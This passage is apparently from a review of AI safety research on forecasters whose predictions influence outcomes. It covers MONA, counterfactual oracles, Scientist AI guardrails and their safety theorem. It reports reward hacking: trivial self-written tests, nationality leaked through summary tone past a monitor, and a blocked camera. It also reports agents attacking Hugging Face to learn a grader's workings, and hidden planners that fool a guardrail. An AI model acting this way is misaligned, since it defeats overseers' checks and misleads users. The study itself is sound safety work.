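Hudson's main theorem is that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster could do better by changing only its own report, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities. Forecasters lose by misreporting the probabilities for the action taken, but they may gain nothing from honesty about the other actions. The decision-maker can extend the incentive by choosing at random among the actions it is willing to take. Hudson also proves that, among scores that don't favor any particular action, outcome or forecaster, only zero-sum ones of this form work, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

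In the experiments, a small network predicted the results of eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. Hudson deliberately let training account for how the predictions affected the decision. With ordinary scoring, the network became more accurate about the actions that were taken, because it steered the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kept improving. Zero-sum competition also reduced steering in a network that had already learned it, and did so faster than simply removing the incentive, at least when the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

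The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In some experiments, Hudson made the two forecasts differ by randomly switching off parts of the network. Dishonesty did not return, but this was a mild test. The decision-maker must also follow the rule when forecasters disagree, which could mean ignoring one forecaster's warning because another was more optimistic. The list of actions must also be detailed enough, because if someone asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence which dish they order. Finally, the theorem covers only forecasters that optimize for a high score, and one with a hidden goal might accept a lower score to achieve it.

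Even if all the assumptions hold, joint scoring only removes a reason for the predictor to mislead its users. The system around it still chooses actions, like the program that plays chess by rating moves.

Boeken and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no competitor. They score the forecast by an estimate of its distance from the true probabilities, which in the bank example leaves only (q − p)². This term could be estimated if the same forecast applied to two identical but independent banks, because the product of its errors for the two would average (q − p)². Announcing an extreme probability would then no longer help the forecaster. The method might suit forecasts about thousands of similar patients, but it is harder to apply to an event that happens only once. Also, if there are several fixed points, they all get the same perfect score.

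### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Myopia makes long tasks harder for a system, because useful early steps often bring benefits only later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", describes an attempt to keep the advantage of myopia without losing foresight. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning combines several actions to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

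Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action to maximise the reward now plus the expected rewards later. MONA trains it to maximise only the reward for the current action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can learn a long plan if the overseer understands why each step helps. It gets no reward for a step that helps only through a later trick the overseer hasn't foreseen.

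Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that all had the same answer, so the code needed to pass them was trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. This held across ten runs of each method.

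In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. The model described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the summaries. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality had little effect on its decisions.

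The third environment was a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With a long planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice, but with MONA it did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original data for a neural-network version of this task, the agent blocked the camera to score twice in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

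The approval must not depend on what actually happens. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with the result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The optimisation was still myopic, but the hidden signals came back, because the copy made better decisions when the summary leaked nationality. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final outcome and rewards each step accordingly recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

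MONA also leaves an agent with a reason to deceive the overseer about the current step, and it can't prevent a trick that needs only one step. It excludes brilliant plans whose merit no overseer would recognise in advance, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at the time. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct. That judgement looks less convincing now that agents have attacked Hugging Face to learn how a grader worked.

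A practical system would probably need a trained model to give the approval, and there is little evidence yet on how well that works. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with classifiers trained to recognise intended and unintended behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned enough to block the camera.

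MONA is harder to apply to a predictor than to an agent. An overseer can judge whether a step in a plan looks sensible without seeing its results, but can't grade a forecast of a bank run without finding out whether the run happened. If depositors read the forecast, the grade also depends on how they reacted to it. Developers could avoid this by grading only forecasts that nobody had read.

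## Can an answer be insulated from its own effects?

A counterfactual oracle is graded only on forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed it in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for a deliberately pessimistic case, in which the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, escaping from its computer would bring it the highest possible reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. If the oracle always shut down before anyone read its answer, it would gain nothing from an answer that leads to its release, but it would also have no reason to give a useful one. Their solution is to hide a few answers at random and score only those.

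### Scoring only the unread answers

The procedure for a single question has four steps.

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o, with no way of telling whether people will read it.
3. Usually, the oracle then gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally, there is an "erasure" and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against that.

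The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as the squared error with a minus sign. Answers that people read add nothing to the expected reward, whatever they bring about. The best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure, and o cannot influence that value because nobody reads an erased answer.

In the previous section's example, the chance of a bank run is 0.05 + 0.9q once a newspaper has printed the forecast q. If the chance is 10% in a week when no forecast is printed, and the grader scores only unprinted forecasts, then the forecast doesn't affect the outcome used to score it. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a forecast of 0% and 0.90 for a forecast of 100%. The extreme forecasts no longer score best, so the oracle can't improve its score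 by calming or frightening depositors.

But the newspaper does print most forecasts. When it prints 10%, the chance of a run rises to 14%. Printing 14% instead would raise it to 17.6%, and the only forecast that stays correct once printed is 50%. The oracle's answer of 10% is accurate for a week in which nobody sees a forecast, but here depositors do see one. They are still better off with 10% than with the correct forecast, because 10% is four points too low but leaves the bank likely to survive, whereas printing 50% leads to an even chance of a run.

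Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same gap in a small experiment. A simple network predicted profits, ranging from 0 to 25, for 26 invented companies. If people read a prediction, the company's actual profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6, while a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on the predictions people read did not, because reading a perfect prediction of the unread case raises the company's profit 30% above that prediction.

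People usually want this gap between forecast and outcome when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes people will act on the predictions and so prove them wrong. In Hudson's hospital example, a patient gets extra care only if the forecast risk of death is above 70%. An insulated forecast would be 90%, so the patient would get the care and the real risk would fall to 20%.

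### What erasure costs

If 1% of answers are erased and only those are scored, collecting 1,000 scores takes 100,000 questions. Raising the rate to 10% cuts this to 10,000 questions but leaves one user in ten without an answer. Scoring the other answers too would speed up training, but it could bring back the reward for influencing readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking several questions at once, so that each erasure yields several scores.

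Erasures can also create work, because an oracle can learn to judge medical treatments only if someone still tests the treatment after an erasure. In *Contest* (2019), a forum thread offering $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, Armstrong gives the example of choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funders commit to picking two teams at random if there is an erasure, paying both for a year and comparing their results. They can then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival.

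The automatic grader must be hard to fool, because it still reads the erased answers. A grader that only subtracts one number from another gives the oracle little to attack. But one participant in the thread wanted the oracle to predict the best future posts on a research forum, and a machine-learning model to measure how closely the predictions resembled the real posts. The participant acknowledged that the oracle's text might attack that model.

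Another participant doubted that erasures were necessary and saw nothing wrong with the fixed point that ordinary retraining reaches. That is fair as a point about incentives, but the fixed point for the bank is 50%, and depositors would much prefer the 10% that an erasure produces.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of answers they believe to be harmless, such as "yes" and "no". Every answer can then be scored, but an answer can still bring about what it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this oracle for questions where publishing the answer would not change which answer is best. Splitting a long answer between several such oracles can defeat the restriction. For example, choosing among 1,024 possible answers takes ten bits. If only five-bit messages are safe, two oracles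 could each supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, users would have to check and score one half before asking for the other.

### Is the unread world an ordinary one?

An oracle that is scored only when its answer is erased will give the best answer for those cases. If erasures are rare, Hubinger and colleagues' warning about improbable conditions applies to them too. Suppose the designers plan one erasure per million questions, and there is one chance in 100,000 that a saboteur has taken over the machine and is erasing everything. Given an erasure, the odds are then ten to one that a saboteur caused it, and an accurate oracle will answer for a world with a saboteur. If the designers instead erased 1% of answers, sabotage would account for only about one erasure in a thousand. Designers who want to lose fewer answers therefore cannot safely make erasures extremely rare.

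A missing answer can also have effects. If depositors are used to a weekly forecast, they may take its absence as a sign of trouble, and the chance of a run in an erased week might be 30% instead of 10%. The oracle would then learn to answer 30%, and the newspaper would print that in ordinary weeks. The newspaper could reduce this problem by explaining that it omits forecasts at random, provided depositors believe it.

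Insulation also fails if people can get the same answer elsewhere. Suppose that after every erasure the newspaper asks a new oracle, until an answer isn't erased. Every week then has a printed forecast, so an erased forecast is scored against an outcome that a later forecast has influenced. If all the oracles give the same answer, the best answer is 50%, the fixed point that erasure was meant to avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore tell users not to repeat a question after an erasure.

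Two newspapers with separate oracles have almost the same problem, even if neither asks twice. Suppose each independently erases 1% of its forecasts. When one newspaper erases its forecast, depositors still see the other's 99% of the time. If both oracles give the same answer q, the best answer satisfies

q = 0.99 × (0.05 + 0.9q) + 0.01 × 0.10

which gives about 46%. The newspapers could get back to 10% by using the same random number, so that both forecasts disappear in the same weeks. They could also count only the weeks in which both happen to disappear, but that would be one week in 10,000. Either way, competitors would have to cooperate, and a developer cannot cooperate with systems it doesn't know about.

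The contest thread contains a version of this problem within a single project. One participant proposed that when the oracle's answer is erased, a person should answer the question instead, with the oracle's help on smaller questions. Wei Dai, another participant, asked whether the oracle might then answer the smaller questions in ways that made the person's final answer easier to predict. Rewarding the oracle only when every answer was erased would prevent this, but with one main question, ten smaller ones and an erasure rate of 1%, all eleven answers would be erased once in 10^22 attempts. The person would also have to answer all the smaller questions without help, which is impractical if there are many.

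### Hostile messages from an unread world

The thread's most unusual objection is that the world the oracle describes might contain a hostile AI. One participant suggested that people commit to spending a week observing events if the oracle stays silent, then writing the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle would predict that message, which could include scientific papers or the locations of disasters. The same participant pointed out that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message. An accurate oracle, even one with no goals of its own, would then reproduce the AI's text for people who might otherwise never have encountered such an AI.

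The risk depends on how far ahead people ask. Suppose such a takeover has a 1% chance of happening each year, every hostile AI sends a message, and every message succeeds. A question about the coming week then carries a risk of about one in 5,000. A year of weekly questions adds roughly another 1%, doubling the year's total risk. A single question about the next ten years carries a risk of nearly 10%.

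A chain of oracles could extend the danger over many years. If people a week from now are asking an oracle about the week after, and so on, a hostile message could pass back one week at a time. Participants found a simple remedy: after an erasure, people stop using oracles for a period as long as the erased question's time horizon. The future that the oracle describes would then contain no other oracles to relay a message. Insurance could compensate anyone who was relying on the answers.

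This does not stop an AI that appears within the forecast period. One reply was that such an AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain something in another, which not every AI would do. Another was to predict writing that is hard to tamper with, such as posts on a research team's private forum. Both make a hostile message less likely but do not rule it out. The safest course is to combine insulation from readers with a narrow output, such as a single percentage, instead of free text. A hostile AI could still cause a run on the bank in the unread week, but it could convey very little through one number.

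### Releasing an answer as an intervention

The Scientist AI design by Bengio and colleagues treats the released answer as a variable separate from the number the predictor computes, and does not rely on hiding real answers. The predictor must estimate what would follow from setting the released answer to any value. For the bank, correct answers would look like this.

| Supposition | Chance of a run |
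|---|---|
| do(release nothing) | 10% |
| do(release 10%) | 14% |
| do(release 50%) | 50% |
| do(release 90%) | 86% |

The top row is the counterfactual oracle's answer, without any erasures. Because the forecast is assumed to be missing due to an intervention, its absence is not evidence of a saboteur. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes a similar change to Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, so that erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning.

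The disadvantage is that users can no longer check forecasts directly against what happens. Developers can score an erased forecast this way, but if the newspaper prints a forecast, nobody finds out whether there would have been a run without it, so users have to trust the predictor's understanding of causes. Bengio and colleagues suggest training that understanding on examples in the do notation generated from causal models, and on the results of small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes.

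They also require that no training signal flow back through the released answer. Training may correct the predictor for misjudging how a 90% forecast would affect the bank, but it may not change the forecast because of that effect. If a real run happens later, a record of it can enter the training data for a future version as ordinary evidence. This rule covers only the training procedure, so developers would have to test whether a trained network internally separates predicting a forecast's effects from choosing the forecast for those effects.

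Depositors may still react badly if no forecast is released. This matters for the guardrail, which compares the predicted harm from releasing an answer with the predicted harm from withholding it. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice, but accept that cases where it carries its own risk need separate analysis.

### Who chooses the forecast?

The table does not settle which number the newspaper should print. In the 2026 design, the scaffold looks for one that the predictor would still give after taking its release into account:

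q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

Here Q is the predictor's answer. For the bank, the equation is q = 0.05 + 0.9q, and the only solution is 50%. The circularity arises when the scaffold chooses what to release, not in the predictor's own task, which has one correct probability for each supposed release. The scaffold could search for a solution by trying every whole percentage and comparing each with the predictor's answer.

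A forecast that satisfies this equation is accurate after publication, while an insulated forecast often isn't. But searching for one can magnify the predictor's errors. Suppose the predictor overestimates the chance of a run by one percentage point in every row of the table. The insulated answer moves from 10% to 11%, but the equation becomes q = 0.06 + 0.9q, and its solution moves from 50% to 60%. Printing 60% raises the real chance of a run to 59%. A slight hidden bias would have the same effect. The method therefore gives a biased predictor the most influence where people react most strongly to its forecasts.

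There may also be several solutions. In the bank example of Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each prove correct. Better evidence about the bank cannot single out one of them, because the outcome depends on which one the newspaper prints. Printing 90% makes a run nine times as likely as printing 10% does. Choosing a forecast is therefore an act that largely decides the bank's fate, even though every option is honest.

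Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold's audited criteria, which may, for example, favour the solution with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. People can at least read such a rule and object to it, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as harm. If the definition covers only catastrophes, it may not distinguish between a quiet week and the failure of one bank, and the choice will then depend on some incidental criterion, such as which solution fits best after rounding. A rule that always favours the solution in which no bank fails will also protect banks that ought to close.

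Sometimes the equation has no solution. If the chance of an event changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will be correct, but a sudden change in people's behaviour can rule out all of them, as in Hudson's hospital. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could then release a number that nearly satisfies the equation. For the hospital, the closest is 70%, which is wrong by 20 points, while anything higher is wrong by more than 50. Given a forecast of 70%, the hospital would withhold the extra care. The guardrail wouldn't block that forecast, because if releasing nothing also means no extra care, releasing 70% makes the patient no worse off.

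A scaffold that minimised the predicted chance of death would instead release something like 71%, although the patient's risk would then be 20%. Either rule uses a forecast to make a treatment decision. It would serve doctors better to give them the insulated answer, labelled as assuming no extra care, or separate forecasts with and without the care, as Boeken and colleagues recommend.

### Cutting only some of the effects

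Designers may want to insulate a system from some of its effects and not from others. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, which predates MONA, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a way to do this for agents. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a suitable reward for. People's political beliefs may be an example. They score an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action, while everything else responded to the action taken.

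In one illustration, an agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 for reaching it by a short one, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. If the person's position counts as delicate, the agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent takes the short path. The agent can respond to changes in the delicate part of the environment, but it has no incentive to cause them.

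In the bank example, depositors' confidence could be the delicate part and printing nothing could be the default. If forecasts affect the bank only through depositors' confidence, the score is the same as under erasure. If they also affect it in another way, for example because a regulator lends money to banks with bad forecasts, a score that includes that effect would again reward the forecaster for steering. Partial insulation therefore suits agents and recommendation systems better than forecasters, which need to be insulated from every effect of their answers.

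Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty through good recommendations. Over 100 runs, the method slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy that rotates learners through separate environments, reduced the drift at first but later increased it because it made the recommendations more accurate.

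The method depends on knowing what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot establish this without further assumptions. When the newspaper erases this week's forecast, fifty earlier forecasts have still affected depositors' confidence. The weeks with erased forecasts therefore show what happens when one forecast is missing from a series, which may be quite different from what would happen if nobody had ever published any.

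Removing the incentive may also not be enough to prevent harm. In the news simulation, readers came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. They think this will be hard to prove.

Insulated forecasts have the same weakness. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast below 8% but panic at anything higher, which raises the chance of a run to 95%. The oracle honestly answers 10%, the newspaper prints it, and the bank almost certainly suffers a run, although nothing in training rewarded that result. To prevent this, someone has to consider the effects of printing the forecast beforehand. The Scientist AI's guardrail could do this, but it would withhold the forecast only if its designers had counted a bank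 run as a harm.

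## Does training without feedback from consequences produce a predictor with no goals?

The guardrail can block only the harms that the predictor reports, so it is useful only if the predictor has no reason to hide any. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that their predictor has no goals at the start or the end of training. It starts as a network with random weights, which is very unlikely to have a persistent goal, because pursuing one in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices. Training then moves it towards the posterior, which depends only on the prior and the data. They accept that the hard part is keeping the network from acquiring goals in between. In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to show that this would happen very rarely.

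### What training may not use

The paper's central rule, Requirement 3.36, applies to the training objective, the procedure that updates the weights and the choice among saved versions of the network. None of these may favour or penalise a predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences of releasing its answers.

The ban on realised consequences excludes ordinary reinforcement learning. It also excludes the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied, so a developer must not keep whichever bank forecaster made the fewest errors after publication. Training must ignore predicted consequences too. Bengio (2025) points out in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a network could work out from its own model of the world, without any contact with engineers, that biased answers would lower its later errors, for example by persuading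 engineers to give it more computing power.

The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. To keep that learning separate from any reward for the effects, the paper suggests splitting the objective into two parts. The first fits the network's beliefs about the past, including how causes work, to the data. The second uses those beliefs to forecast the future. The software blocks corrections from the second part to the first, so a forecasting error can change how the network applies its beliefs but not the beliefs themselves.

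### Relabelling the future

Requirement 3.36 specifies what developers must leave out of their code. Bengio and colleagues also want a mathematical property that a training process either has or lacks. Suppose two banks, A and B, will open next year, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. If we swap A and B in every future event and leave the past unchanged, an honest predictor should give the same answers as before, because it has no evidence about anything the swap changes. If it gives A a 6% chance of a bank run, it must give B 6% too.

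In general, a relabelling σ is a one-to-one rearrangement of the possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every relabelling,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where σy is the statement y after relabelling. The posterior has this property because it follows from the prior and the data, and relabelling changes neither. So does a useless predictor that answers 50% to every question.

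A network with random weights almost certainly lacks the property, because it will make different errors about A and B. The paper therefore requires only that the training process treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. If training turns one network into another with some probability, it must turn the relabelled version of the first into the relabelled version of the second with the same probability. A process that rewarded forecasts for driving customers from A to B would break this rule, because it would favour one predictor over its relabelled version.

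This requirement stops the training process from preferring one bank to the other, but it doesn't stop goals from arising. Suppose a process always produced a predictor with a hidden goal of favoring one of the banks, A in half of training runs and B in the other half. The process would treat mirror images alike and so satisfy the formal rule, although every predictor it produced would have a goal. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

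They also argue that an objective which rewards particular outcomes would break both the formal rule and Requirement 3.36, but they leave the exact relationship between the two to future work.

### A random walk that forecasts can steer

The paper illustrates the property with a marker that starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each step, the system releases a forecast of the chance that the marker will move right. The real chance equals the forecast, except that it never goes below 25% or above 75%. Every forecast between those limits is therefore correct, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another.

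A predictor with a hidden goal could use this freedom to bring the marker to +5. It would announce 75% whenever the marker was left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right. The marker would drift to +5 and stay nearby, and every forecast would be correct.

The relevant relabelling swaps left and right. It preserves the prior because the paper assumes that, beforehand, every possible set of forecasts is equally likely. A consequence-invariant predictor must then satisfy

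Q(right | marker at z) = 1 − Q(right | marker at −z)

A predictor that steers towards +5 forecasts 75% at both +2 and −2. The equation requires those two forecasts to add up to 100%, so this predictor doesn't satisfy it.

| Effect of the forecasts | Forecast at −2 | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at +2 | Satisfies the equation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Steer towards +5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
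| Steer towards 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Steer away from 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the case in the third row. A target at the point of symmetry is its own mirror image, so the property does not rule out a predictor that steers towards it. The fourth row follows from the same equation, and so does a predictor that holds the marker near +5 if it has wandered right and near −5 if it has wandered left. The property excludes a preference for one side but allows steering that treats both sides alike.

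In a second version, the positions form a ring, and a random draw made after the predictor's release sets where the marker starts. No position is special in advance, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to give the same forecast everywhere and can't steer the marker to any particular position.

Real outcomes rarely have such a counterpart. A relabelling can swap "the bank fails" with "the bank survives" only if the two are equally likely given the past and the swap preserves everything else that the prior connects with bank failures. The paper says the protection gets stronger as more relabellings swap a harmful event for a different one that the predictor can also be asked about. It calls this caveat critical but does not analyse it.

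### The guardrail and the dangerous predictor

The safety theorem concerns a predictor whose answers pass through a guardrail. The designers first name a harmful event H, such as the system copying its own weights to an outside server. Before the scaffold releases an answer q, the guardrail asks the predictor for the probability of H if the scaffold releases q, and again for its probability if the scaffold releases nothing. It converts both to log-odds, where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), and subtracts:

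increase = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing))

Here c is the system's working context. The guardrail counts a negative result as zero and withholds the answer if the increase is at least a threshold α.

Using log-odds makes the rule very sensitive to rare harms and much less sensitive to common ones. Suppose α is 0.1. An answer that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million increases the log-odds by 0.69, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the risk from 50% to 52% increases the log-odds by only 0.08, so the guardrail allows it, although it adds 20,000 times as much risk. This is reasonable for catastrophes, which should start out very improbable, but would be a poor choice for a harm that is already likely.

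A predictor is "dangerous" if its guardrailed answers, over the whole period of use, raise the log-odds of H by more than a second limit, A_safe, compared with releasing nothing. (A later section covers how small increases can add up.) This definition takes the probability of H from the posterior because a dangerous predictor would underestimate it.

The definition therefore relies on the posterior to determine what causes harm, which data alone often can't settle. Suppose doctors mostly request forecasts for their sickest patients. The records will show more deaths among patients with forecasts, which fits both the theory that forecasts cause deaths and the theory that sicker patients get more forecasts. Other evidence, such as randomised trials or the order of events, may help. But if the posterior still gives most of its weight to a wrong theory, a predictor that agrees with it can cause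 harm without counting as dangerous. Even where the posterior is right, the paper has to assume separately that the guardrail would keep the total risk within A_safe if the predictor matched the posterior exactly.

### The theorem

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors refer to bands of predictors with nearly the same loss, which measures overall disagreement with the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad limits how much training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

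The proof takes a few lines. Write P_t for probabilities after t steps of training and B for a band. Adding up over the bands gives

P_t(dangerous) = Σ P_t(dangerous | B) × P_t(B)

P_t(dangerous | B) is at most C_bad × P_0(dangerous | B) by the definition of C_bad, and P_0(dangerous | B) is at most R_shell by the definition of R_shell. Each term in the sum is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell × P_t(B). Since the probabilities P_t(B) add up to one, the sum is at most C_bad × R_shell.

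The proof does not depend on what "dangerous" means. It would work equally well for "good at predicting chess games", a property that training reliably produces, and the product of the two factors would then have to be large. The authors acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once the assumption about C_bad is granted. Formally, they require only that C_bad be finite, but in the example above, a C_bad of one billion would raise the bound to one, which rules out nothing. The argument therefore depends on two claims about real networks: that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss, and that training does not concentrate on them.

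A fallback result does not depend on either claim. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and its guardrailed answers become as safe as the posterior's would be. The result does not cover a network whose training stops earlier, as all real training does.

### How rare are dangerous predictors?

The paper's main illustration is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severely harming 100 healthy users would take 100 misjudged replies per user, so that the predictor would have to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

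That number holds only if the errors are independent. If one predictor in 1,000 has a single flaw that makes it underestimate the danger of all slow manipulation, at least one in 1,000 makes all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues correctly say that their figure of one in 100 is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without something close to independence, there is little reason to expect R_shell to be tiny.

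Bengio gives a similar example from the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes about 100 moves, a player who moves at random has a 10^−200 chance of playing well throughout. Strong Go programs exist because good moves aren't independent: a program that has learned to find one can usually find the next. Developers found such programs by rewarding wins. The Scientist AI's training offers no such reward for causing harm, so the argument depends heavily on the ban on consequence signals. But the absence of that reward doesn't show that harmful errors would be independent of one another.

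An appendix to the paper makes the idea more precise by treating a predictor's errors as a vector with one dimension for each query. In the simplest case, the vector is equally likely to point in any direction. A predictor is dangerous only if an unusually large share of its squared error lies in the dimensions that matter for H. If 10,000 out of a million dimensions matter, the average share is 1%, and by the paper's formula the chance of a share of 2% or more is below 10^−849.

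Suppose instead that the network's errors come from only 100 shared features, one of which governs its estimates of harm. The average share is still 1%, but the chance of a share of 2% or more is about 16%. This chance depends on how many ways the errors can vary independently, and a network that reuses the same internal features for many queries may have far fewer of these than it has queries. The paper acknowledges that its estimate can break down if harmful errors lie in the directions in which networks with equal loss vary most.

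Their case for a small C_bad is that the training procedure has no information about which predictors are dangerous. It uses gradients and the curvature of the loss, which could be correlated with danger only by accident. They expect the logarithm of the resulting increase to grow no faster than the number of coordinated errors that the harm requires. Even so, with 10,000 errors and a constant of proportionality of one, training could multiply the dangerous fraction by e^10,000, or about 10^4,343, which is more than enough to offset a starting fraction of 10^−849. The argument therefore needs the errors to vary in vastly more independent ways than there are errors to coordinate. They call this the favourable case but don't prove that real networks are in it.

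LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) puts the conclusion more strongly, describing accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other because the objective penalises the errors that deception would require. The penalty helps when it moves the whole network closer to the posterior. But predictors in a narrow band have almost the same loss, so the penalty can't separate safe ones from dangerous ones. A low average loss also doesn't rule out a few bad answers. The paper requires training to give real weight to questions about harm, but if these got 1% of the weight and a predictor erred on only one in a million of them, those errors would account for a hundred-millionth of the total weight.

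The paper also rules out starting from an existing language model, which would be easiest, because the guarantees rely on training with text rewritten to show its sources. Such a model has also already learned a good deal about how people pursue goals, so the argument that random initial weights are harmless would not apply to it. The paper suggests fine-tuning one as an experiment, but the model would not fit the theorem's description of the starting point.

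### If planning helps prediction

The most serious objection is that training for accuracy may itself favour a planner. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post, argues this about a predictor trained only on fixed data, whose answers nobody acts on during training. Such a predictor constantly makes small decisions about which inputs to attend to, which calculations to run first and when to stop and answer. Training improves these decisions because better ones give more accurate predictions. In a hard enough domain, the post argues, a general ability to choose means to an end will beat any collection of special tricks. If the predictor later becomes able to affect the world, that ability would naturally extend to using the new options for the same end. The post presents this as a default expectation, not a proof.

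This objection bears on both factors in the theorem. If an inner planner caused the 10,000 misjudgements in the chatbot example, they would share a purpose rather than be 10,000 coincidences. If planning also improves accuracy, then networks with planners may be common in the low-loss bands, and training would favour them for a reason unrelated to consequences. The ban in Requirement 3.36 would not prevent this, and neither would the formal rule, which allows goals to arise as long as it treats their mirror images alike.

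A commenter on the post replied that gradient descent would remove such a planner before it became dangerous. An early, clumsy version would sometimes mistake training for deployment and distort a prediction to influence events. The next update would weaken whatever had made the prediction less accurate, and no reward for the influence would offset this. The post's author answered that a planner might behave exactly like a harmless predictor throughout training, at first out of ignorance and later to hide its aim. The commenter responded that a network that predicts well in training and crashes once deployed would also fit the training data, and that this fit is no reason to expect either outcome.

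The commenter's argument is strong against planners that act on their aims during training. It is weaker against a planner whose aim doesn't affect the network's outputs until the network faces a situation unlike anything in its training. Such an aim doesn't reduce accuracy during training, so gradient descent has no error to correct. It is an open question how often such an aim would arise, and neither side of the exchange offered any experiments.

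Bengio and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter whether the errors come from a hidden planner. A network may plan well when it predicts a chess champion's next move and still report honest probabilities of harm. It becomes dangerous only if it repeatedly misleads the guardrail, and they argue that the required pattern of errors is rare among predictors with the same loss, whatever produces it.

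The first half of this reply is right, and it answers anyone who thinks that the ability to plan is itself the danger. The second half mostly restates the assumption in dispute. A network can easily produce one particular pattern of answers out of an astronomical number, because a small change to the weights can alter thousands of answers at once. The paper includes a term for how far the random starting distribution departs from an even spread over predictors, but does not estimate it for a real network.

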